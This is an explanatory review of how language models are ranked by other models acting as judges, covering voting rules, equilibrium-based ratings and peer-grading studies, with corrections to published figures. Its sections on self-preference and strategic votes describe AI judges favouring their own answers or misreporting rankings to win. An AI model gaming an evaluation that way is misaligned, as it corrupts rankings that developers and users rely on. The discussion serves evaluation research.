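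In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve the problems the other models wrote. Software compares each solver's answer with the one supplied by the model that wrote the problem, but that answer may be wrong, or the problem may have no single answer. When the two answers differ, GPT-5.4 decides whether the problem is sound and which answer is correct. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems. This step still relies on a model judge, which is also a contestant, but it decides questions of fact that others can check. Xu and colleagues repeated the step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. Among the problems both kept, they chose different answers only twice, and each was wrong once.

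## Six models ranked by formal voting rules

Auto-Arena's judges compare two models at a time, so a simple majority decides each battle. When judges rank several answers at once, different reasonable ways of combining their rankings can produce different winners. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models rank each other's answers, combined the rankings under eight voting rules and compared the results with Arena's leaderboards. (A different team wrote *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*.) The voting rules come from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. Gao, Liu and colleagues call their approach game-theoretic, although the experiment involves no search for an equilibrium.

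### Six judges and six answers

The six models were the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet. Every model answered every question. Each then read all six anonymized answers, including its own, and ranked them from best to worst. It could not declare ties or add an explanation.

The judging prompt listed three criteria, which changed with the task. They were accuracy, rigor and clear explanation for mathematics, and originality, structure and expression for creative writing.

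The 664 questions came from seven existing tests: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), IFEval (following instructions), MBPP (writing short programs) and a creative writing set. Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write three new sets of 50 questions, which the models couldn't have memorized: GenMath (advanced mathematics), GenChinese (Chinese language) and GenOverall (general ability).

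### How the rules work

Suppose five judges rank three answers. Three choose the order A, B, C, and two choose B, C, A. In head-to-head contests, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

| Rule | What it calculates | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean place (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | B |
| Borda | Two points for first place, one for second | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
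| Copeland | Head-to-head wins minus losses | 2 | 0 | −2 | A |
| Dodgson | Swaps needed to beat every rival (fewer is better) | 0 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Instant-runoff | First-place votes in the first round | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |

B wins under the Borda count because no judge ranks it last, while two judges rank A last. With six answers, first place would earn five points and last place none.

Copeland ignores the size of each victory. A wins both its contests and comes first, even though both were close.

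Dodgson's rule counts how many swaps of neighboring answers in the judges' rankings each answer would need to beat all the others. A already beats them all and needs none. B needs one judge to swap it with A, which would turn its 2–3 defeat into a 3–2 win. C needs four swaps.

Instant-runoff counts only first places. It eliminates the answer with the fewest, C in this case, and moves any votes for that answer to the judge's next choice. It then repeats the count until one answer is left. Reversing the order of elimination gives the ranking A, B, C.

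Kemeny–Young compares whole orders instead of scoring each answer. For every possible order, it counts how many of the judges' pairwise preferences the order contradicts:

- A, B, C contradicts 4. The two dissenting judges each prefer B to A and C to A.
- B, A, C contradicts 5. Three judges prefer A to B, and two prefer C to A.
- B, C, A contradicts 6, and the other three orders contradict between 9 and 11.

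So A comes first. If more than half the judges submit the same ranking, Kemeny–Young always returns that ranking, regardless of the others. This protects the result from a few judges with unusual rankings, but it doesn't correct a bias that a majority shares.

Whether A or B should win is an old debate, and it is still unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. An answer that beats every rival head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century philosopher who thought it should always come first. His contemporary Borda thought the margins mattered too. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives an example with 100 voters and five candidates in which four of the candidates can each win, depending on the voting rule.

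Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one judge ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such a cycle can't arise if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each judge has one favorite spot and likes candidates less the farther they are from it. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for this pattern in MMLU results, treating three performance measures as the judges. The pattern held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 settings, or 41%.

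Kemeny–Young can handle cycles, but the number of possible orders grows quickly. Six answers have 720, which a computer can check almost instantly. Twenty have more than two quintillion, so large contests need shortcuts. The method is also easy to get wrong by hand. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues combine the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, and give the result as B, A, C. The correct result is A, B, C, because it contradicts three pairwise preferences and B, A, C contradicts four.

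### Eight names for about five rules

Some of the eight rules are the same rule under different names. A Borda score is a fixed number minus the sum of an answer's places, so sorting by Borda score gives the same order as sorting by average place. "Spearman aggregation", which picks the order with the highest total Spearman correlation with the judges' rankings, nearly always gives that order too. "Kendall aggregation" picks the order with the highest total Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is the same rule as Kemeny–Young, because tau falls by a fixed amount for each pair that a judge ranks the opposite way.

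Yet the published scores for these two equivalent rules differ. On the seven existing tests, Kemeny–Young's average tau with the Arena ranking is 0.030 higher than Kendall aggregation's. That gap is larger than Kemeny–Young's 0.026 lead over Dodgson, which is a different rule.

Ties are the most likely cause. Six judges can split 3–3 on a pair, and then Kemeny–Young has more than one best order and the program must pick one. If each judge independently preferred the better answer 75% of the time, about two of the 15 pairs would be tied on a typical question. How a program breaks these ties can evidently matter as much as the choice between two good rules.

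With more data, the choice of rule matters less. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that had attempted each of 120 problems from four mathematics competitions 80 times. Answers were either right or wrong, so no judges were involved. On each competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy, and the mean tau with that order was 0.93 to 0.95. A few less common voting rules and some methods that weighted problems by difficulty differed most from it, with taus as low as 0.68.

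### Results on single questions

For each question, Gao and colleagues combined the six rankings into one and measured its correlation with Arena's ranking of the same models. They report Pearson's correlation, but both sides are usually lists of places from 1 to 6, which makes it the same as Spearman's rho. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect list of six lowers it by 0.057. Kendall's tau converts directly into errors:

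pairs in the wrong order = 15 × (1 − tau) / 2

A random order gets 7.5 of the 15 pairs wrong on average.

In the revised paper's main comparison, on GenOverall, Kemeny–Young has a median correlation of 0.571, compared with 0.371 for the best single judge. Instant-runoff has a negative mean, and Dodgson has a slightly higher mean tau than Kemeny–Young. The size of Kemeny–Young's gain over the best single judge is uncertain because another table in the study gives 0.600 and 0.486 for the same questions.

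The table converts the published mean taus for the seven existing tests into the average number of wrong pairs per question. "Best single judge" means whichever of the six models did best on that particular test.

| Test | Kemeny–Young | Dodgson | Borda | Best single judge | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | unclear |
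| IFEval | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| MBPP | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| GPQA | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| C-Eval | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 |

Kemeny–Young gets an average of 3.7 pairs wrong across the seven tests, slightly fewer than the best single judge (4.1) and clearly fewer than a typical one (5.3).

Even Kemeny–Young's small lead over the best judge depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues point out that its median correlation on GSM8K (0.771) is higher than the 0.714 of the November version of GPT-4o, which they call the best individual model. But the May version's median is also 0.771. On five of the seven tests, at least one judge equals or beats Kemeny–Young's median, and on C-Eval the November version has a higher mean as well, 0.376 against 0.365.

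As with the council of twenty models, voting is useful in practice because nobody has to know the best judge in advance. The November version of GPT-4o was the best judge on four tests and the May version on three. Skill at answering would have been a poor guide to skill at judging. The panel placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet second on GSM8K, but Sonnet's own rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.29 with Arena's, less than half that of either of those GPT-4o versions.

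Pooling judges doesn't always help even that much. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers that contained advertising. A majority vote of eight judges agreed with people about as often as the best single judge did, and less often than a small Qwen model trained on human preferences. The judges' verdicts overlapped in a structured way, so an extra judge didn't necessarily add independent information.

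### Why instant-runoff did so badly

Instant-runoff does about as badly as a random order, or worse, partly because it discards most of each ranking. If all six judges put the same answer first, the other five answers have no first-place votes and are tied for elimination from the start. The tie-breaking rule, which could be as arbitrary as alphabetical order, then decides ten of the 15 pairs, even if the judges agreed on every place.

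Arbitrary tie-breaking on its own should produce a score somewhat better than chance, because the first-place votes carry some information. Scores below chance suggest that the tie-breaking order happened to run against the human ranking or that the program had a bug. The GSM8K figures contain an error, because they give instant-runoff a mean correlation of 0.569, but the published quartiles and maximum allow a mean of at most 0.46.

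These results are therefore weak evidence against using instant-runoff for its intended purpose, choosing a winner. They do show that it is unsuitable for ranking six models with only six voters.

### Results on whole tests

Gao and colleagues also averaged each model's place over all the questions in a test and compared the resulting ranking with Arena's. The table compares this with a ranking by accuracy, the share of questions each model got right. Creative writing has no correct answers, so it has no accuracy score.

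| Test | Correlation, Kemeny–Young | Kendall's tau, Kemeny–Young | Wrong pairs out of 15 | Correlation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.941 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.319 |
| Creative writing | 0.914 | 0.867 | 1 | |
| MMLU | 0.919 | 0.733 | 2 | 0.932 |
| GPQA | 0.907 | 0.733 | 2 | 0.311 |
| C-Eval | 0.714 | 0.467 | 4 | 0.227 |

With six models, one or two misordered pairs change the correlation a lot. Of the 720 possible orders, six get at most one pair wrong, 20 get at most two wrong and 98 get at most four wrong. A random order would match or beat the GSM8K result less than 1% of the time and the C-Eval result 14% of the time. The models also come from only two companies, and three are versions of the same product, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would rank a wider field.

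Gao and colleagues say that voting matches human rankings better than accuracy does on every test, but on MMLU accuracy has the higher correlation, 0.932 against 0.919. The gap in tau is larger, 0.894 against 0.733. With six models, a tau of 0.894 is possible only if there are ties, and it fits three tied pairs with the other 12 in the same order as Arena's human ranking. So accuracy apparently reversed none of Arena's pairs, while voting reversed two.

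The large wins over accuracy also need careful interpretation. Models of this generation nearly always answer GSM8K's questions correctly. Accuracy's tau there (0.086) is consistent with six tied pairs, which suggests that the test was too easy to separate the models. The judges' higher tau shows that their rankings reflect something other than correct answers, perhaps clearer explanations, and that Arena's voters tend to like the same models.

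### What counts as the human ranking

The human ranking for each benchmark is Arena's leaderboard for the nearest category: mathematics for GSM8K, Chinese for C-Eval, coding for MBPP, and the overall leaderboard for MMLU and GPQA. Arena's voters read different answers to different prompts, and no person voted on any of the answers in this study.

This limits the question-level results no matter how good the judges are. Suppose Haiku, a weak model overall, writes the best answer to one question. A perfect judge would put it first, and the correlation with Arena would fall. So the judges may have been right about some of the 3.0 pairs counted as wrong on a typical GSM8K question. That count also can't be compared with per-vote agreement.

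The dataset-level results avoid this problem, because one-off successes mostly average out. But the test questions still differ from those behind the leaderboard, as the council's emotional dilemmas did. A disagreement with Arena on C-Eval could come from the judges or from the difference between exam questions and what Chinese-speaking visitors ask a chatbot.

A cleaner design has people and models judge the same answers, so any difference between their rankings must come from the voters. In their study of data analysis, Sun and colleagues used the same 500 comparisons to fit one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and a separate one to each model judge's votes.

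### Mathematics and creative writing

Gao and colleagues conclude that voting works best on tasks with clear criteria, such as mathematics. On single questions, the vote does match Arena better on GSM8K than on creative writing, with 3.0 wrong pairs against 4.3. The match is also more consistent on GSM8K, where the correlation falls below 0.60 on a quarter of the questions, compared with below 0.31 on a quarter of the writing questions.

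Over the whole test, the difference nearly disappears, and each ranking puts one pair of models in the wrong order. Judges may disagree with Arena about which of six stories is best, but their errors mostly cancel out across 100 prompts. A developer can therefore use such a vote to rank models on creative writing with plenty of prompts, though a vote on one story is much less reliable.

On C-Eval, averaging across questions hardly helped. The panel put 5.0 pairs of models in the wrong order on a typical question and 4 over the whole test. The top four models' average ranks were all between 2.76 and 3.26, so close that a different sample of questions could easily have changed their order.

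C-Eval also shows that having right answers isn't enough. It is an exam in subjects such as law and medicine, but the prompt for judging Chinese answers covered grammar, clear expression and suitability to the context, but not correctness. If Gao and colleagues used that prompt for C-Eval, they told the judges to grade exam answers on style.

Mathematics doesn't always give the best results either. MMLU had slightly fewer wrong pairs per question than GSM8K. On GenMath, the new set of advanced problems, Kemeny–Young's mean correlation was 0.563, compared with 0.695 on GSM8K, perhaps because the judges couldn't solve the harder problems. Arena's mathematics voters may also ask easier questions than these.

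### Votes for one's own answer

Each judge ranks its own answer along with the others, so Gao and colleagues could compare the average place a model gave itself with the average place its five peers gave it. Models ranked themselves higher than their peers did in 27 of 42 cases (six models on seven tests), though Gao and colleagues say they did so consistently. Haiku ranked itself higher on every test, while Sonnet ranked itself lower on six of the seven.

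The largest gap was on IFEval, where Haiku's average place was 3.58 in its own rankings and 4.84 in its peers'. Near-random ranking could explain this without self-preference, because it would move any weak model toward the middle of its own list. A judge that ranked at random would place itself at 3.5 on average, and Haiku placed itself between 3.46 and 4.38 on all seven tests. Its rankings also had almost no correlation with Arena's on IFEval, C-Eval and MBPP.

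To test whether voting reduces the effect of self-preference, Gao and colleagues ran Kemeny–Young twice. Self-inclusive aggregation used all six judges' rankings, and self-free aggregation left out the ranking by the model being placed. The two gave similar results. Removing a model's own ranking moved it by 0.13 places on average, while the average gap between where a model ranked itself and where its peers ranked it was 0.34 places.

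Pooling six votes by any method would produce a smaller figure, though Gao and colleagues credit the voting rule. If they had averaged the places, removing a model's own vote would have moved it by a sixth of the gap, or 0.06 places. Under Kemeny–Young, models moved by more than twice that. For example, the November version of GPT-4o ranked itself at 1.84 on IFEval, while its peers ranked it at 2.76. Removing its own vote would have changed a plain average by 0.15 places, but it changed the Kemeny–Young result by 0.42. Some of the extra movement is probably noise from ties, since six judges can split evenly and five can't, but the comparison gives no reason to think that Kemeny–Young resists self-preference better than an average does.

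Rankings that included self-votes matched Arena slightly better than rankings that left them out, as Li and colleagues also found with Peer Rank. A model's ranking of the other five answers is useful even if the model is biased about its own, but self-free aggregation discards that ranking along with the self-vote.

### Strategic votes

A judge could improve its own chances of winning by ranking itself first and by falsely ranking a strong rival low. In the example with five judges, B wins under Borda by 7 points to 6. If two of the three judges who prefer A falsely rank B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins. Under Kemeny–Young, B's supporters can't change the result here by falsely ranking A last, because the other three judges are a majority with identical rankings.

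The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting a preference. It applies to every deterministic rule that chooses one winner from three or more candidates, provided that any candidate can win and no single voter always decides the result.

Gao and colleagues say that they do not study strategic voting, and their design leaves little room for it. The answers are anonymous, and judges don't see each other's rankings. To vote strategically, a model would have to recognize its own writing and guess which answer came from its closest rival. Strategic voting would be a greater risk if developers trained models to do well on a leaderboard that used those models' votes.

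*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models can vote strategically when they have the information to do so. In each of 600 small elections, the model is given its true preferences, everyone else's votes and the voting rule. A program then tries every possible vote to check whether a dishonest one would have given the model a better result. The paper reports no results for language models, but it cites an experiment with more than 100,000 simpler neural networks, in which Borda was comparatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff comparatively hard. Instant-runoff, the rule that ranked the six models worst, may therefore be among the safest against dishonest judges.

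### Shorter rankings

Ranking every answer becomes harder as the number of models grows. Gao and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the work.

In the first, judges on GSM8K read all six answers but ranked only their top three, and the rest counted as tied for last. The mean correlation with Arena fell from 0.695 to 0.635, about the effect of swapping two adjacent models in a ranking. The drop is small because a top-three ranking still orders 12 of the 15 pairs, leaving only the three pairs among the bottom answers tied.

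In the second, sparse design, each judge sees only three answers. Gao and colleagues tested it on Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the original six. This design saves more reading but collects much less information, because a ranking of three answers compares only three pairs. With six judges and six answers, each question gets 18 verdicts instead of 90. If each judge's three answers were drawn at random, about a quarter of the pairs would get no verdict on a given question. Over 100 questions, though, each pair would get about 120 verdicts, so the sparse design is much better suited to ranking models over a whole test than to ranking the answers to one question.

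## Ratings from game equilibria

Borda, Kemeny–Young, Elo and Bradley–Terry all give every prompt the same weight, so a request that appears a hundred times in a test counts a hundred times. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed ratings that stay the same when someone adds copies of a model or a prompt, a property known as clone invariance. They treat the choice of models and prompts as a game and take the ratings from its equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

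### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, start from a case like rock-paper-scissors, in which model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each model wins one of its two matches, so all three have an average win rate of 1/2. They then add a copy of C, which ties with the original.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Weight at equilibrium | Equilibrium rating |
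|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

B moves to first place only because it has one more opponent it can beat. Bradley–Terry would also put B first, because it orders models by win rate when every pair plays equally often.

The equilibrium rating is based on a game in which two players each secretly pick a model, and the player whose model wins takes the point. A player who always picks A loses to one who always picks C. But nobody can gain on average against a player who picks A, B and C a third of the time each, so this mix is a Nash equilibrium. With the copy added, the two versions of C share C's third. A model's rating is its average result against this mix. A beats B, loses to both versions of C and ties with itself, each a third of the time, so it scores zero, as do the other models.

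The full method, which Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash averaging, uses the log-odds of winning as the payoff, the same unit as a difference in Bradley–Terry scores. The two versions of C could split their third in any proportion, so there are many equilibria. Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads the weight most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains that in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A blend of two different equilibria with equal entropy would have higher entropy than either, so only one equilibrium can have the highest.

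If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the rest are rated only on their results against it. A small change in results can therefore change the ratings sharply. Suppose A beats B in 82% of their matches, B beats C in 82%, and C beats A in 50.1%. The three form a cycle and tie. If C's share against A drops to 49.9%, A takes first place, and B falls from a tie for first to last place, far behind C.

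Nash averaging also works for models and tasks. One player picks a model, and the other picks the task on which it will do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 entrants, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place, even though the best programs had apparently overtaken people on average scores. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs. They also warned that the method is harsh because it weights tasks as an adversary would, and that it doesn't let users choose the weights.

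### How often judges' preferences form cycles

The example with the copy depends on a cycle, which LLM judges rarely produce in practice. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows the results for four sets of three models. "Cycles" are cases where the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The other columns treat near-even preferences as ties and also count contradictions involving ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C.

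| Three models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles | GPT-4 Turbo, ties included | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 0.25% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| One ahead, two close | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.25% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one behind | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 22.9% |
| All close | 2.9% | 8.5% | 2.0% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's highest rate was 2.9%, or 23 of the 805 instructions.

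Most of the contradictions in the table therefore involve ties, and many of these are reasonable. A judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C, yet still see that A is better than C. Published contradiction rates are hard to compare because definitions differ. For example, *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as circular when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) says earlier research found that inconsistent preferences are common and worse in weaker judges. In Xu and colleagues' data, that is true of the weaker judge only when ties are counted.

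Two later studies also found few cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles. A third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle, but eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which could form one. Gupta and Kumar also tried ranking the systems in the order that contradicted the fewest verdicts. Compared with ranking by win rate, this corrected one pair of systems for one judge, got one more pair wrong for another and made no difference for the other two.

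Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, on school texts and student essays. The judges' rates of strict cycles all round to 0.0%, but the study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the texts, which prevents many cycles from appearing. Contradictions involving ties were still common, but their frequency was a poor guide to the quality of the final ranking. They occurred in 27% of triples of school texts for the small Gemma 3 4B and about 10% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet the two judges' rankings matched the human one about equally well (Spearman's rho of 0.68 and 0.69).

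Averaging over many prompts removes most of the remaining cycles. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over all 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's overall preferences contained no cycles. A cycle appeared when they used a single verdict per comparison, with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen.

### What round-robin tournaments add

Even without cycles, the choice of reference model affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn. On average, only 61% of models kept the same place between any two of the resulting rankings. They therefore tried a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The table compares this with AlpacaEval's usual method, which compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo. The human ranking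 is Arena's from September 2024, with a correction for answer style. The last column is calculated from tau.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference model | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| One reference model, corrected for length | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

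The round robin fixed four or five pairs, while correcting for length fixed 17 or 18. Xu and colleagues attribute the round robin's gain to its handling of inconsistent preferences, but it also uses about ten times as many comparisons, which would make the ranking more precise even with a perfectly consistent judge. They reduced the number of comparisons with a tournament in which each new model meets only about log₂(n) opponents of similar strength, where n is the number of models already ranked. The tournament's ranking matched Arena's almost as well as the full round robin's did.

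The scarcity of cycles weakens one argument for equilibrium ratings. If Bradley–Terry scores fit the results exactly, adding a copy of a model doesn't change them, because the calculation already accounts for the strength of each opponent. But adding copies of a prompt changes how often one model beats another, so it can change a Bradley–Terry ranking even when there are no cycles.

### A game with a prompt player

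In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) deal with repeated prompts by adding a third player. The "prompt player" chooses a prompt, the "king" and the "rebel" each choose a model, and a judge compares the two models' answers.

| Judge's verdict | King gets | Rebel gets | Prompt player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the king's answer | 1 | −1 | 1 |
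| Slightly prefers the king's answer | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers the rebel's answer | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strongly prefers the rebel's answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| King and rebel chose the same model | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The prompt player earns points when the two answers differ in quality, whichever is better, so it chooses prompts that separate the models. The task player in Nash averaging instead chooses the hardest ones. The penalty in the last row stops both sides from settling on the same model. If they did, every prompt would score zero, and the prompt player would have no basis for choosing among them.

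A model's rating is the change in the king's payoff if the king switched to that model while the other two players kept to their equilibrium choices:

rating of m = (king's payoff with m) − (king's payoff at equilibrium)

No switch can improve on an equilibrium, so the best possible rating is zero.

This game has many equilibria, and they produce different rankings. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which every player makes a single fixed choice. In some of these, the only prompt chosen is a request for a small Python function, on which Gemini 1.5 Flash beat all 16 other models, so it would rank first because of that one prompt.

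Picking the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer works, because the prompt player and the king can both gain at once. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the highest-entropy equilibrium, both usually swerve. Giving each driver a second, identical way to go straight changes the ratings, because the highest-entropy equilibrium is then one in which one driver always swerves and the other never does.

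Their solution is to follow a path from a fixed starting point. At each step, a player chooses option a with a probability proportional to

t(a) × e^(payoff of a / τ)

where t(a) is the option's starting weight and τ is called the temperature. When τ is high, payoffs hardly matter and players stay close to their starting weights. As τ falls toward zero, they increasingly choose whatever pays best against the others, and the path ends at an equilibrium. In all but exceptional games, it leads to only one.

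Equal starting weights would make this path depend on copies. With one coding prompt and nine copies of an email prompt, the email prompts would start with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the starting weights by a new measure, affinity entropy. For exact copies, the version they used simplifies to

H = 1 − Σ (total weight of each group of copies)²

This is highest when every group has the same total weight, so the coding prompt gets half and the nine email prompts share the other half. All nine have the same payoff, so as τ falls, their combined probability always equals what a single email prompt would have in their place. The copies therefore don't change where the path ends.

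Under this method, two prompts count as copies if they produce the same payoffs for every pair of models, even if one is about tax and the other about poetry.

### What 500 repeated prompts did to the rankings

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, with answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times, four in each order, for a total of 544,000 verdicts. At first, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places.

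They then tried to bring down the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by adding up to 500 copies of prompts on which it did badly. Its Elo rank had already fallen sharply with 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking throughout. When they replaced affinity entropy with ordinary entropy, the equilibrium ranking changed too, so affinity entropy's treatment of copies protected the ranking, not the use of an equilibrium alone.

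They also tested a second kind of equilibrium, in which the players can coordinate their choices, as drivers do with a traffic light. It was equally stable but put Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in a three-way tie for first.

The guarantee covers only exact copies, which users rarely produce. Two people who want the same email rewritten will word the request differently, and the models' answers will differ too. Liu and colleagues tested near-copies by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs, and the equilibrium ranking changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts. But this noise is very small, since changing one of the eight verdicts on a pair by a single step, such as from a tie to a slight preference, moves the average by 0.06.

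Clone invariance also doesn't correct for a biased judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in a ranking it alone had judged, and if it favours its own answers, it does so on original prompts as well as copies. Liu and colleagues warn for this reason that the results aren't an objective assessment of the models. They also don't compare their rankings with human votes, so the experiment shows that the ratings resist manipulation but not that they match people's preferences better than Elo does.

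### Prompts that people repeat because they need them

Equilibrium ratings ignore repetition even when it reflects what users want. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts ask for help with emails, and model X always answers them better than model Y. The other 20 are about code, and Y always answers those better. X wins 80% of the comparisons and would have a large lead in an Elo ranking. In Liu and colleagues' game, the 80 email prompts count as one prompt and the 20 coding prompts as another, so X and Y tie, even though most users would have been better off with X.

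If visitors had sent only 20 email prompts, and X's developer had submitted the other 60 to improve X's ranking, the tie would be the better result. The two cases produce identical verdicts, so no calculation based on the verdicts alone can distinguish them, and someone has to find out where the prompts came from.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory. If each prompt is a voter, a rule may reasonably ignore copies of a candidate, but a hundred people with the same opinion should have a hundred votes. They argue that protecting only against copied candidates isn't enough for a site like Arena, where anyone can submit any prompt any number of times. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, add that the people who submit prompts to Arena may not be typical of those who use language models. That is a good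 reason to doubt Arena's mix of prompts, but not to count every distinct kind of prompt equally. Similarly, a survey with too many young respondents should be reweighted to match the population, which giving each age the same weight wouldn't do.

Liu and colleagues also argue that Elo gives developers a bad incentive. They simulated developers who repeatedly released whichever new model would rank first. The models became increasingly specialized in the skills that the original prompts tested most when ranked by Elo, but improved in all the skills when ranked by equilibrium ratings. Success in this simulation means having a broad spread of skills, but some specialization would serve users well if they needed one skill far more than the others.

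In practice, equilibrium ratings don't weight all prompts equally. Most of the weight in Liu and colleagues' game went to a small set of prompts that separated the leading models. A common request that all the leading models handle well would get little or no weight, even if weaker models often fail at it. That request might still matter to someone choosing between two cheap models.

These ratings can also leave open which model is best. Marris and colleagues developed a related method that doesn't require choosing an equilibrium and applied it to LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks with checkable answers. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) tied for first because each was strong at different tasks, such as coding for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. Marris and colleagues consider a tie the right result when no model is best at everything. But a tie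 is less useful to a company that has to choose one model and will use it mostly to write summaries.

One alternative is to rank models separately for each kind of use. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, estimate a different equilibrium for each prompt, task or group of users, and count every model with a positive weight as a winner. They use equilibria because a varied group's combined preferences can form a cycle. Someone who mostly writes emails can then look up the winners for emails, however many other people ask about code. A single overall ranking would still require deciding how much emails and code each count.

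## Twelve models grading one another, and favouring their own answers

In *PeerRank*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write a set of test questions. Several models independently wrote the same ones, so prompts can repeat even when no users are involved. Every model then answered all the questions and scored every answer, including its own. Margalit and colleagues later renamed the method Agents-as-Peers. It gives every judge the same weight, unlike Li and colleagues' Peer Rank.

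### Questions the models wrote

The twelve models came from nine companies and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each wrote 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice, and all 420 were used unfiltered. Every model answered each question in at most 200 words, with search results only for current events. Each model then judged the answers without web access, reading all the answers to a question together and giving each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Excluding self-scores, there were 12 × 11 × 420 = 55,440 scores in each of three judging conditions.

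A human annotator later read all 420 questions. Six models had written the same puzzle, word for word, about five machines that make five widgets in five minutes, and five had asked for the capital of Australia. Merging exact copies and rewordings left 346 distinct tasks. A puzzle that appears six times counts six times, which helps the models that solve it, although Margalit and colleagues say that the repetition favours no model because all of them answer the same questions. The effect is probably small here, since most repeats are famous puzzles and trivia that nearly all the models handle well. Margins of error that treat the 420 questions as independent would still be too narrow.

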